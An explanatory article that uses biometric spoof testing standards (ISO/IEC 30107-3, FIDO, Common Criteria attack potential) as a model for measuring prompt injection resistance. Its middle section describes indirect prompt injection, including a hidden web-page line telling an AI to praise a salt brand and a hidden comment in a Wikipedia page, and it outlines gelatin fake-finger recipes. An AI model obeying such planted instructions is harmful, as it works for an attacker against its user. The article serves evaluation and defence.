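# Biometric spoofing tests as a model for reporting and certifying prompt injection resistance

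## What does a spoof test measure that an accuracy test does not?

A biometric system recognises people automatically by a physical or behavioural trait, such as a face, fingerprint or voice. Such systems unlock phones and open gates in some offices and airports, and banks use face recognition to check that new customers are who they claim to be. Laboratories run accuracy tests to measure how often a system mistakes one person for another and how often it fails to recognise the right person. They run spoof tests to measure how often it accepts a fake, such as a printed photo, a mask or a finger cast in gelatin. A product can do very well on accuracy and badly on spoofing, so phone platforms and industry bodies now set separate limits for each.

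AI developers have a problem that seems similar. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in the emails, documents or web pages that an AI system reads. Developers publish figures for how often these attacks work, but in different forms. Biometric testers have been producing figures of this kind for two decades.

### Enrolment, comparison and the threshold

A biometric system enrols a user by capturing a trait, such as a fingerprint, with a sensor. Software then extracts features from the capture and stores them as a template. For a fingerprint, the features are mainly the positions where ridges end or split. When somebody later presents a finger, the software extracts its features and compares them with the template.

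*Biometric Authentication in Automatic Access Control Systems*, guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), explains that this comparison differs from a password check. A typed password either matches the stored one exactly or doesn't, but two images of the same face always differ a little in angle, lighting or expression. The software can therefore only score how similar the new sample is to the template, and somebody has to set the decision threshold, which is the minimum score that counts as a match.

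Whatever the threshold, two kinds of error remain. The false accept rate (FAR) is the share of attempts by impostors using their own unaltered trait that the system wrongly accepts. The false reject rate (FRR) is the share of legitimate users' transactions that it wrongly refuses. A transaction may include several captures before the system reaches a decision. Engineers also measure errors per comparison, using the false match rate and the false non-match rate.

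Raising the threshold lowers one error and tends to raise the other. *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (2020) gives figures for one face recognition system at four settings, from strict to lenient. The last column covers people who wore makeup to look like someone else.

| False match rate (%) | False non-match rate (%) | Makeup impersonations accepted (%) |
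|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.274 | 0.000 |
| 0.010 | 0.083 | 2.103 |
| 0.100 | 0.028 | 6.308 |
| 1.000 | 0.028 | 17.056 |

At the strictest setting, the system falsely matches one stranger in 100,000, but it also fails to recognise the right person about once in 16 comparisons. Loosening the threshold by one step reduces those failures to below one in 1,000 but produces ten times as many false matches. Operators usually prefer a stricter threshold because a genuine user can try again, according to the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the authentication rules from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

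### An impostor who makes no effort

The word "impostor" misleads here. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rulebook of an industry body that certifies authentication products, sets out how a laboratory arrives at a false accept rate. Volunteers enrol and then use the system normally, while the laboratory stores their samples. Afterwards, software compares each person's template with samples from other people, and the laboratory counts the matches:

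FAR = accepted impostor transactions ÷ all impostor transactions × 100

Testers call the people in this procedure zero-effort impostors because they don't try to deceive the product. The rulebook notes that the attacker "will spend no effort" to pass as a different individual, so the metric does not measure how the product would behave under a dedicated attack. It also repeats a caution from the international vocabulary of biometrics that comparisons of this sort "do not accurately model operational system behaviour in the presence of impostors".

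The figure is nonetheless often treated as a measure of overall security. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) describes the zero-effort impostor as the weakest adversary, but also as the baseline that standards and benchmarks emphasise. Product documentation for consumers uses the same baseline. Apple puts the probability that a random person could unlock someone's device at less than 1 in 1 million for Face ID and less than 1 in 50,000 for Touch ID, its fingerprint reader, rising to as much as 1 in 10,000 for a user who enrols five fingers. These numbers are useful for judging the risk from a stranger who finds a phone and tries a thumb on it, but they cover only random people, not attackers who prepare a spoof.

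A determined attacker can do more than present their own thumb to the sensor. NIST points out that biometric traits are not secrets, since anyone can photograph a face and people leave fingerprints on the things they touch. A presentation attack, or spoof, is showing the sensor a fake or altered trait to deceive the system. Presentation attack detection (PAD) is the automated part of a system that tries to tell such attacks from live users.

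At the setting where one stranger in 10,000 gets a match, about one makeup attempt in 48 does, a rate some 210 times as high. Similarity scores averaged 0.945 for genuine users, 0.057 for strangers and 0.168 for made-up attackers. Most of the attackers still scored too low to match, but their scores spread much more widely than the strangers' did, so the highest cleared the threshold.

The threshold has some effect on whether spoofs succeed. The strictest setting in the table stopped every makeup attack, though it also rejected many genuine users. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with custom silicone masks that had a similar result. The masks succeeded in up to 28.2% of attempts at a false accept rate of 0.1%, but the systems kept them out at 0.01%.

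Face recognition systems often accept better copies. In several studies that Ibsen and colleagues review, the systems accepted printed photos and replayed videos more than 90% of the time. Ibsen and colleagues themselves tested T-shirts printed with somebody's face, which the wearer presents to the camera while hiding the real face. When the attacker knew the reference image, for example from an identity document, two systems accepted about 99% of these shirts.

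Ibsen and colleagues also note that the systems that perform better on real faces appear more prone to spoofs. A good photograph of the owner contains the owner's features, so a matcher that reliably finds those features will find them in the photograph too. Recognising a face and detecting a fake one are separate abilities, and an accuracy test measures only the first. The same low false accept rate is therefore compatible with a spoof success rate of nearly zero or nearly one hundred per cent, depending on the fake and on what the system does to detect it.

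### Gelatin fingers

For fingerprints, experiments with gelatin fingers made this hard to ignore. Researchers already knew that silicone rubber fingers often fooled optical readers, which photograph the print. Capacitive readers, which sense the conductivity of skin, usually rejected silicone. Gelatin holds water, which makes it electrically more like skin. Tsutomu Matsumoto of Yokohama National University measured 23% moisture in a gelatin finger and 16% in a live one, and their electrical resistance was also close. Silicone gave no reading on either measure.

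*Importance of Open Discussion on Adversarial Analyses for Mobile Security Technologies* (Matsumoto, 2002) describes two recipes for fake fingers. In the first, a cooperating person pressed a finger into plastic softened in hot water, and the team filled the mould with gelatin and chilled it. The plastic cost 350 yen and the gelatin 200 yen a packet. The second recipe needed only a fingerprint left on a surface, not the person's cooperation. The team captured the print with a digital microscope, cleaned up the image on a computer and etched it into a circuit board, which served as the mould. This mould cost 70 yen and each finger 50 yen.

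Five people in their twenties to forties took part in the main experiment, which covered 11 fingerprint systems. On each system, the team made 100 verification attempts for each of the four combinations of live and gelatin fingers at enrolment and verification, and counted the acceptances. The live-finger results served as a comparison.

All 11 fingerprint systems tested in *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems* (Matsumoto et al., 2002) accepted gelatin fingers, at what the paper called "extremely high rates". Two of the systems came with live-finger detection. The team listed this feature as unknown for the other nine, and complained that suppliers rarely disclosed whether their systems had any such defence.

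With only five volunteers, and just one in the experiment with lifted prints, the tests could not support a precise estimate for the wider population. They could still show whether cheap fakes worked at all on products already on sale, which was the question at the time. Matsumoto concluded that assessors should examine security against fraud as well as accuracy. Buyers then had little other information about resistance to attack. In *Body Check*, an early magazine test of biometric products, eWeek told readers that the only way to learn how well a system resisted attack was to attack it themselves.

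### Separate limits for separate errors

Google gave much the same reason when it changed its rules for Android phones. Mohan (2018) wrote in *Better Biometrics in Android P* that false accept and false reject rates describe accuracy well for random inputs, but are not very useful for judging resilience because neither accounts for an active attacker. Android 8.1 had therefore introduced two further measures. The spoof acceptance rate (SAR) covers recordings and copies of the owner's trait, such as a photo or a replayed voice, and the other measure covers mimicry, such as someone imitating the owner's voice.

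The two sets of limits now stand side by side, and the difference between them is striking. For its strongest class of biometric unlock, Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* requires a false accept rate of 1 in 50,000, or 0.002%. The same class permits an overall spoof acceptance rate of up to 7%:

0.07 ÷ 0.00002 = 3,500

A phone can thus qualify for the top class while accepting spoofs 3,500 times as often as it accepts strangers. This ratio compares the maximum rates allowed, so an actual phone may do better on either. Spoofers do not necessarily open more phones than strangers do, because they must first obtain the owner's trait and make a usable copy. Once somebody has done that, the low acceptance rate for strangers does little to protect the owner, since a phone at the spoof limit accepts about one attempt in 14.

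The 7% was based on what the industry could already do. Mohan explained that most fingerprint readers scored about 7% at the time, which made it a reasonable starting point for other kinds of biometrics. It could be tightened later.

NIST's guidelines also set separate limits for accuracy and spoofing. They require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better against zero-effort impostors. They recommend, but do not require, a spoof acceptance rate below 7%, a limit 700 times as high.

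### Prompt injection

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, works from text that comes from the company that operates the product, the user, and material the system looks up. Prompt injection is text or other content that makes the system follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who supplies the instruction. In direct injection, the user is the attacker and types the malicious instruction into the ordinary interface. In indirect injection, the user is innocent, and the attacker places the instruction in outside material that the system may later read on the user's behalf, even though the source of that material has no authority to direct the system. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a soup recipe from a web page whose author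 has hidden a line telling any AI that reads it to praise a certain brand of salt. The injection has worked if the summary praises the salt.

Hiding such a line is easy. In a mock search application, Greshake and colleagues (*Not what you've signed up for*, 2023) placed an instruction in a comment in the source text of a Wikipedia page on Albert Einstein. Visitors would not ordinarily see the comment, but the model read it. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a risk guide for industry and public authorities, lists emails and documents as other hiding places, and mentions special characters that software processes without displaying.

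Biometric specialists also use the term "injection attack", but for something unrelated to prompt injection. In a biometric injection attack, the attacker replaces the sensor's output with false images or data, for example by feeding a prepared video to software that expects a live camera.

Like biometric accuracy tests, the usual AI benchmarks leave out deliberate attacks. Developers commonly report how well a model answers exam questions or completes tasks, but nobody in those tests is trying to subvert it. A false accept rate at least involves an impostor, though one who makes no effort to imitate the real user.

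Some evidence suggests that accuracy tests and attack tests measure different things. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 leading models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, were only slightly harder to attack (r = −0.31), and the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

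Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate link between exam scores and attack resistance, and within Anthropic's Claude family the more capable models resisted attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues think that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. Either way, a buyer could not have inferred the attack results from the exam scores, just as a phone owner cannot infer a spoof acceptance rate from a false accept rate.

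Biometric testers responded to that problem by measuring attacks separately from accuracy, using specified fakes and stated levels of attacker effort. Some programmes certify the results. Could prompt injection success rates be specified as carefully, and certified against attackers of a defined strength?

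## What must a spoof test report under ISO/IEC 30107-3?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish ISO/IEC 30107, the international standard on detecting biometric spoofs. It has four parts. Part 1 defines the terms, and Part 2 defines data formats for passing on spoof detection results. Part 3 explains how to test spoof detection and what to report, and Part 4 adapts those tests to mobile devices.

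Part 3 first came out in 2017. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), adds a metric that combines accepted attacks with rejected users, and an annex on the roles people play in a test.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (2023) limits the ISO/IEC 30107 series to attacks in which somebody presents a trait or a fake to a sensor that is working properly. This excludes attacks that replace the sensor or tamper with the connection behind it, and therefore excludes biometric injection attacks. It also excludes morphing, in which a person enrols with a photo blended from two faces so that both people match it later. A report can therefore meet every requirement of the standard without covering an attacker who bypasses the sensor.

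### Detector, capture subsystem or full system

To fool a biometric system, a fake must look natural to the detector, produce an image of good enough quality, and have features close enough to the owner's to match the template. ISO/IEC 30107-3 distinguishes three levels of evaluation by how many of these checks a test includes, and the report must state which level applies. The level describes how much of the system is tested, not how hard the attacks are.

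An evaluation of the PAD subsystem tests only the detector. The laboratory can see the detector's decision or score for each presentation, and can run the test on stored images.

An evaluation of the data capture subsystem tests the detector and the quality checks together, and the laboratory sees only whether the device captured a sample. If an iris camera captures no image of a fake eye, the tester may be unable to tell whether the camera detected the fake or rejected the image for poor quality. The laboratory therefore reports an acquisition rate, the share of attacks of one kind from which the device captures a usable sample.

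A full-system evaluation adds the comparison with the template, so an attack succeeds only if the system accepts the fake as the owner. Phones usually get this kind of test because, according to ISO/IEC's final draft of Part 4 (2023), their biometric components are typically closed, with no access to internal results.

The report must also state what the attacker wants. An impostor wants the system to recognise them as somebody else, while a concealer, such as a person on a watch list, wants to avoid being recognised. A concealer's fake doesn't have to match anyone, so the two attacks have different full-system metrics, and those below are for impostors.

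### A small test, worked through

Suppose that a laboratory tests a face recognition system on a door. It makes a printed photo and a silicone mask of each of ten people, and presents every photo and every mask ten times. Genuine users make 500 presentations. Each presentation counts as one transaction, and the laboratory keeps the threshold fixed. The results are invented:

| | Presentations | No response | Classified as attack | Classified as genuine | Accepted by full system |
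|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photos | 100 | 20 | 78 | 2 | 1 |
| Silicone masks | 100 | 4 | 66 | 30 | 12 |
| Genuine users | 500 | 5 | 15 | 480 | 475 |

The photos are one species and the masks another. A species is a class of attack instruments that testers make by the same method, differing only in whose trait they copy. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one species that the detector classifies as genuine:

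APCER = attacks classified as genuine ÷ all attack presentations of that species

Photos: 2 ÷ 100 = 2%

Masks: 30 ÷ 100 = 30%

The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) measures the opposite mistake, the share of genuine presentations that the detector classifies as attacks:

BPCER = genuine presentations classified as attacks ÷ all genuine presentations = 15 ÷ 500 = 3%

Sometimes a system doesn't react at all, for instance because a fake finger is too unlike skin for the reader to register it. The report must give the share of such cases for each species, called the attack presentation non-response rate (APNRR), and the equivalent share for genuine users, the bona fide presentation non-response rate (BPNRR):

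APNRR = attacks with no response ÷ all attack presentations of that species

Photos: 20 ÷ 100 = 20%

Masks: 4 ÷ 100 = 4%

BPNRR = genuine presentations with no response ÷ all genuine presentations = 5 ÷ 500 = 1%

The laboratory has to define a non-response, for example as no image within five seconds, and decide when one counts as a classification error. In the invented test, non-responses stay in the total but don't count as errors. If the laboratory counted the five non-responses for genuine users as errors, the BPCER would rise from 3% to 4%.

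The main figure for the full system is the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of impostor attacks of one species that the system accepts. It appears as IAPMR in older reports.

IAPAR = attacks accepted by the full system ÷ all attack presentations of that species

Photos: 1 ÷ 100 = 1%

Masks: 12 ÷ 100 = 12%

The detector let 30 mask presentations through, but 18 of them didn't resemble the owner closely enough to match. So the same masks succeed 30% of the time against the detector and 12% of the time against the product that contains it. A reader who compares one vendor's APCER with another's IAPAR may mistake this difference for a difference in quality.

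The false reject rate (FRR) covers every reason a genuine user fails to get in. Here, five got no response, the detector stopped 15, and five passed the detector but failed to match. Counting the missing responses follows the FIDO Alliance, which treats a transaction as a rejection if every attempt fails to produce a sample.

FRR = (5 + 15 + 5) ÷ 500 = 5%

The metric new to the 2023 edition adds the two together at the same threshold. It is the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR):

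RIAPAR = FRR + IAPAR

Photos: 5% + 1% = 6%

Masks: 5% + 12% = 17%

### One rate for each species

The invented laboratory could have combined its attacks and reported that the detector missed 32 of 200, or 16%. That figure doesn't match the miss rate for either photos or masks, and it depends on how many of each the laboratory used. With 900 photo presentations and 100 mask presentations, the combined rate would fall to 4.8%, even if the detector's miss rate for each type stayed the same.

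For an accuracy test, a laboratory can recruit volunteers who resemble the intended users, but spoof testers have no such population to sample from. ISO/IEC points out that a fake finger's age, thickness, moisture, temperature and mix of materials can all affect the detector. Varying them produces tens of thousands of possible species from current materials alone. A proper statistical analysis would need hundreds of thousands of presentations, and its error rates still wouldn't apply to the next new material.

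The standard gives an example with ten species. System 1 detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, which is 90% of all attacks. System 2 detects 85% of the attacks from each species. In a security analysis, System 1 is worse despite its higher overall detection rate, because an attacker who learns about the tenth species can get in every time. System 1 would be the better choice only if something else prevented attackers from using that species.

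The problem gets worse as the number of species grows. Take a test with 14 species and 150 tries for each, which makes 2,100 attacks in all. If 84 succeed, the overall rate is a respectable-looking 4%:

84 ÷ 2,100 = 4%

All 84 successes could come from a single species, though, with the other 13 never succeeding:

84 ÷ 150 = 56%

An attacker using that species would succeed more than half the time. The test size in this example is realistic. iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022), a guide from a commercial test laboratory, lists 14 species and 2,100 attack presentations for a FIDO evaluation. For face recognition in remote identity checks, FIDO limits the overall rate to 4% and also sets a separate limit for each species, which would catch this case.

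### The worst-species rule

A reader with 14 separate rates may still want one figure. ISO/IEC recommends taking the highest rather than the average, but only among species that require no more than a stated attack potential (AP), a graded measure of the effort that an attack takes:

APCER at a given AP = the highest APCER of any tested species at or below that AP

Suppose the printed photos in the invented test belong to an easy grade and the silicone masks to a harder one. The detector's figure is then 2% for the easy grade and 30% for the harder one, which includes both species because an attacker who can make masks can also print photos. Laboratories can summarise IAPAR in the same way. They must report the separate rate for each species, but the worst-species figure is optional.

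The argument for the highest rate is that attackers will use the most effective fake within their means, if they know which one it is. They may also use species that the laboratory never tried, and ISO/IEC considers the highest observed rate a more reliable guide to security in that case too. Less informed attackers, who pick a fake at random or because it is easy to make, would succeed at a lower rate.

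The highest rate is also harder to lower artificially. A laboratory can lower the average by adding species of fake that are easy to detect, but adding species can never lower the maximum. However, a laboratory that searches harder for weaknesses will tend to report a higher maximum for the same product, so two maximums are comparable only if the tests were similarly thorough.

ISO/IEC describes a two-phase method for finding fakes that work. The evaluator first tries a range of fakes, then runs much more extensive tests on the ones that got through. If a fake falls short in the second phase, the evaluator should still try to improve its recipe or how people present it. Under the strictest version, a fake counts as successful if it is misclassified once in each phase.

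Evaluations under the Common Criteria, an international framework for testing the security of IT products, take the same reasoning further. A product fails if the evaluator can build a "golden fake" that works repeatedly, within the agreed limit on effort, even if the product detected most fakes in a functional test.

### Errors on genuine users

If a report covered only attacks, a useless detector could get a perfect score. A detector that classifies everything as an attack has an APCER of 0% for every species, but its BPCER is 100% because it also rejects every genuine user. A less extreme version is more likely in practice, since a vendor can submit a product at a threshold too strict for any customer to tolerate. A buyer therefore learns little from a low APCER without the BPCER at the same threshold.

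ISO/IEC 30107-3 requires both the APCER and the BPCER for a detector and doesn't allow the laboratory to average them. If the detector produces a score, the laboratory may plot one rate against the other across all thresholds. It may also fix the APCER and report the resulting BPCER. For example, BPCER20 is the BPCER at the threshold where the APCER is 5%, or one attack in 20.

The laboratory must also define a representative group of genuine users and justify the definition. A vendor might define a proper fingerprint presentation as one with a perfectly clean finger. A test that excluded everyone else would produce a low BPCER, but real users have dry, dirty or damp fingers, and the detector's false alarms may be most common among them.

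For the full system, RIAPAR adds the share of attacks accepted (IAPAR) to the share of genuine users rejected (FRR). ISO/IEC illustrates it with two threshold settings. At the stricter setting, the system accepts no attacks but rejects 65% of genuine users, for a RIAPAR of 65%. At the looser one, it accepts 41% of attacks and rejects 1% of users, for a RIAPAR of 42%. In another example, a tuned threshold gives an IAPAR of 3% and an FRR of 4%, for a RIAPAR of 7%.

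ID R&D, a company that sells spoof detection software, gives a more realistic example with 10,000 genuine samples and 1,000 attacks. The detector rejects 420 of the genuine samples, the matcher rejects another five, and three attacks are accepted. The FRR is therefore 4.25%, the IAPAR is 0.3%, and the RIAPAR, their sum, is 4.55%. Almost all of the RIAPAR comes from the detector's false alarms. The arithmetic is correct, but ID R&D has a commercial reason to favor the metric because it promotes its own product as having few false alarms.

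The sum gives a percentage point of accepted attacks the same weight as a percentage point of rejected users, although a bank and a gym would weigh them differently. It ranks the setting that accepts 41% of attacks above the one that accepts none. It also gives a product with a 1% IAPAR and a 16% FRR the same 17% as the invented system got against masks. The metric is acceptable only because the standard also requires IAPAR and FRR to be reported separately, so a reader can see where the total comes from.

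### What else the report must disclose

The introduction to ISO/IEC 30107-3 warns that error rates from similar tests are not necessarily comparable, and that another laboratory may be unable to reproduce them. An APCER above zero proves only that the species can succeed. A tester with more practice might get a higher rate from the same materials. VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a vendor's glossary entry, by contrast describes the standard as a way to make two results comparable.

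The standard responds by requiring a long list of details about the test, in addition to the rates. The main ones are:

| The report must describe | Why it affects the rate |
|---|---|
| The system's configuration and settings, and what the tester knew about its defences | A tester who knows how the detector works can choose materials to suit it |
| How the testers made the fakes, including the skill, time, materials and equipment | These show what effort an attacker would need |
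| Whether the testers tailored the fakes to this system, and whether instructions are public | A tailored fake may work better, and public instructions make it easier to copy |
| How the testers obtained the traits | A mould from a cooperating person can be better than a print lifted from a glass |
| The number of species, materials, people copied, and fakes made per person | A high count of attacks may come from only a few fakes |
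| Each participant's role and experience with spoofing | Skilled people may succeed where beginners fail |
| How often the testers used each fake, and under what supervision | Some fakes wear out, and a guard might notice a mask |
| The number and length of presentations allowed, and what happens after a failure | More tries and more feedback help the attacker |

The number of people copied, whom the standard calls sources, matters because the risk can differ from person to person. In the invented test, 30 of 100 mask presentations got past the detector. With ten people and ten tries for each mask, every mask could have got through three times, or three masks could have got through every time and the other seven never. In the first case everyone faces a moderate risk, and in the second a few people have almost no protection. ISO/IEC therefore requires the laboratory to break down the detector's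 results by source as well as by species.

The report must give the number of people in each role in the test, describe their experience with spoofing and record any overlap between roles. The person who designs a fake may also present it to the sensor, for instance, because they know best how to use it, but nobody should present a copy of their own trait. In an impostor test, the person presenting the fake must not be enrolled in the system as a genuine user at the time. Otherwise the sensor might pick up their real finger beneath the fake one and accept that instead.

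A fake's durability can also affect the results. Gelatin fingers wear out sooner than silicone ones, so a gelatin finger may no longer match its recipe by its twentieth presentation. The laboratory must report how many times it presented each fake, although it may give a range or an estimate. It must also report any changes to the recipe or the presentation method during the test.

Much of this may never be made public, because a detailed recipe for a successful fake would help attackers. The standard therefore allows laboratories to issue additional summary reports that generalise or leave out sensitive information. A buyer who has only the summary may know the success rate without knowing how much work the attacks took. Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking, BixeLab offers guidance on interpretation* describes a related concern from BixeLab, another test laboratory,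 which finds that people often compare and summarise results apart from the conditions that produced them.

### No levels and no pass marks

ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no maximum APCER or IAPAR for products, and it has no "Level 1" or "Level 2" for them to pass. Only an evaluation can conform to the standard, not the product tested. A laboratory could find that a phone accepts 56% of masks, and its evaluation would still conform if it followed the procedure and reported everything the standard requires.

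Companies often wrongly believe that the standard defines levels of testing, which VU Security calls "the most repeated mistake in the industry". iBeta opens its guide by claiming that the standard "establishes two main levels" of testing. It corrects itself later in the guide, saying that products can't become ISO certified because ISO standards include no limit that indicates certification. NIST, which oversees the accreditation of American laboratories for these tests, forbids iBeta and its customers to claim otherwise.

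Levels 1 and 2 are part of iBeta's own programme, which sets the cost of materials and the share of attacks that a product may accept. iBeta has since added a Level 3, which includes custom-made, hyper-realistic masks, according to *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored article in Biometric Update. This required no change to the standard. FIDO also sets its own pass marks.

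Part 4 of the international standard helps explain the confusion because it includes one programme's rules, FIDO's requirements for mobile devices, in a separate clause (ISO/IEC, 2024). The general profile for mobile devices also contains some numbers, such as a minimum of six species, but only as best practice.

A claim such as "ISO/IEC 30107-3, Level 2" is therefore incomplete. VU Security advises buyers to ask which laboratory ran the test, when, on which version of the product, and which level of the laboratory's programme the product passed. Vendors most often omit the date and the version. A result from two years ago does not show whether the product resists fakes that testers have developed since.

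## How is an attacker's effort graded?

The worst-species rule in ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers attacks up to a stated attack potential, so someone has to grade the effort each species takes. Printing a photo from social media is easier than casting a silicone mask. It is harder to rank either against an attack that takes a layman a month or one that takes an expert an afternoon.

Security evaluators first graded attackers' effort for ordinary IT products. Under the Common Criteria, they score an attack on several factors, such as time and skill, and the total determines its attack potential. ISO/IEC 30107 took its definition of the term from the Common Criteria, as Busch noted in *PAD on Smartphones* (2014).

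Unlike most attacks on software, a spoof requires a copy of somebody's face or fingerprint. BEAT (Biometrics Evaluation and Testing), a research project the European Union funded from 2012 to 2016, adapted the scoring to biometric products. Its advisers included the German, French and Spanish cybersecurity agencies.

ISO/IEC 19989, *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020), connects the Common Criteria with biometric testing. Part 1 contains binding rules for rating attacks, though ISO has marked it for revision. Part 3 builds on the test methods of ISO/IEC 30107-3 and contains worked examples of attack potential for spoofs.

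### Six factors

The FIDO Alliance grades an attacker's effort on six factors taken from BEAT: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity, equipment, and access to the victim's trait. *Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to direct attacks*, a BEAT report by Tekampe, Merle and colleagues (2014), explains how to judge them.

Elapsed time covers creating an attack and showing that it succeeds. For a fake finger, this includes trying out materials and studying the product's defences.

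Expertise is the attacker's general skill, not their knowledge of the particular product. The layman level requires only an ordinary education. A proficient attacker knows the published attacks and can adapt them, while an expert can devise new ones. Some attacks need several experts from different fields, such as materials science and physics.

Knowledge of the target covers information about the product itself. The manufacturer may publish a sensor's resolution on its website but share the design of the spoof detector only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, or only with a few of its own staff.

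The window of opportunity describes how hard it is to get access to the product. The attacker needs a copy to practise on while developing the attack, which is easy to get if shops sell the product. On the victim's device, a guard or a limit on the number of tries can narrow the window. Tekampe and colleagues call the window easy if the fake works within about three tries, medium if it takes five to ten, and difficult if it takes more than 50.

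Equipment ranges from standard items, such as phones and video cameras, to specialised instruments that are expensive and require training. Bespoke equipment, such as a research printer with its own inks, is at the top of the scale.

How hard it is to obtain the victim's trait depends on the trait and on how good a copy the attack needs. Fingerprints and photos of faces are easy to obtain, but few people publish a 3D scan of their head. Tekampe and colleagues counted obtaining the trait as part of elapsed time, whereas FIDO lists it separately. ISO/IEC 19989 also requires evaluators to consider that many traits are exposed and easy to copy. CEN's *Personal identification — European requirements for biometric products* (2024), a draft from the European standards body, lists two more factors, degree of scrutiny and replicability.

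The factors depend on each other. A layman might need weeks to make a fake finger that a proficient attacker could make in a day. Tekampe and colleagues therefore tell evaluators to score every useful combination and keep the lowest total, since attackers will take the easiest route. If an evaluator overlooks that route, the attack will be rated harder than it is.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

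Some attacks take months to develop but only minutes to repeat. A single score for time or expertise would hide this difference. Smart card evaluators already scored the two phases separately, and BEAT adopted their approach.

In the identification phase, the attacker devises the attack and shows that it works on the product. This may produce step-by-step instructions. In the exploitation phase, the attacker or someone else follows those instructions to attack the victim's device. With fake fingers, most of the identification work goes into finding the golden fake for a given scanner.

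Common Criteria's *Characterizing Attacks to Fingerprint Verification Mechanisms* (2011), a guide for evaluators, scores a series of example attacks in this way. Most of the points come from identification, the first phase. According to the guide, its ratings therefore hold only until an attack is published. Later attackers can then skip much of that phase, and the rating falls.

### Scoring a gelatin finger

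The guide uses these points for each phase:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
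| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

The table has no row for access to the victim's trait. The guide leaves out the effort of obtaining the trait because that effort depends on circumstances outside the product and is hard to measure objectively.

One of the examples closely follows Matsumoto's second recipe, which uses a lifted fingerprint to make a circuit-board mould. The target is an optical fingerprint reader that checks how the skin distorts. This check stops more than 80% of fakes until the attacker finds one that reliably passes.

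| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under two weeks: 2 | Under a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 5 | 0 |

5 + 0 = 5 points

The equipment counts as standard because the attacker can order the circuit board from a manufacturer. Etching it at home would require specialised equipment and add at least 4 points, but the grade is based on the lower-scoring route.

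The guide then converts the total into a rating. A high total is good news for the product, because it means that the attack is difficult:

| Total points | Attack potential required | Strongest attacker that the product resists |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Basic | None that earns a rating |
| 20–27 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
| 28–34 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
| 35–42 | High | Moderate |
| Above 42 | Beyond High | High |

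The last column assumes that no easier attack succeeds. The gelatin finger scores 5 points, well within the lowest band, so the fingerprint reader fails all five levels of the Common Criteria's vulnerability assessment. All 5 points come from identification, so the score could drop to zero once the recipe is public.

The guide's other examples of fake or reactivated prints cover a wide range:

| Attack on a fingerprint reader | Identification | Exploitation | Total |
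|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing on a print left on the sensor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake from a mould of the finger, no spoof detection | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fake from a mould, efficient spoof detection | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Fake from a mould, highly efficient spoof detection | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Fake reconstructed from a stolen template, no spoof detection | 25 | 0 | 25 |

A fake finger cast from a mould of the victim's finger scores 1, 10 or 22 points, depending on the product. Attack potential therefore depends on both the attack and the product. Better spoof detection explains only part of the increase. In the 10-point example, 5 points come from the vendor selling only to institutions and restricting information about the scanner.

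Limiting the number of tries also increases the effort an attack takes. The Common Criteria guide gives another example, a biometric injection attack, in which the attacker bypasses the sensor and submits stored fingerprint images until one matches. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, this takes about 1,000 tries on average, or about an hour at three seconds each. If the system locks for an hour after every three tries, the attack takes over 13 days of continuous access. The guide assumes that the attacker has access only a third of the time, so the attack takes 39 days. The delay adds 7 points for elapsed time, which raises the total from 24 to 31 and the rating from Enhanced-Basic to Moderate.

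### FIDO's Levels A, B and C

The maker of a mass-market phone can't choose who buys it. FIDO assumes that attackers can easily get the product and need only public information about it, so it leaves the window of opportunity and knowledge of the target out of its grading. A separate FIDO rule limits the number of tries on the victim's device. FIDO doesn't distinguish identification from exploitation.

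Instead of adding points for the remaining four factors, FIDO sorts attacks into three levels:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day | Up to a week | More than a week |
| Expertise | Layman | Proficient | One or more experts |
| Equipment | Standard | Standard or specialised | Specialised or bespoke |
| Access to the trait | Immediate or easy | Moderate | Difficult |
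| Face examples | Printed photo, photo on a phone screen | Paper mask, video of the person on a screen | Silicone or theatrical mask, 3D-printed face |
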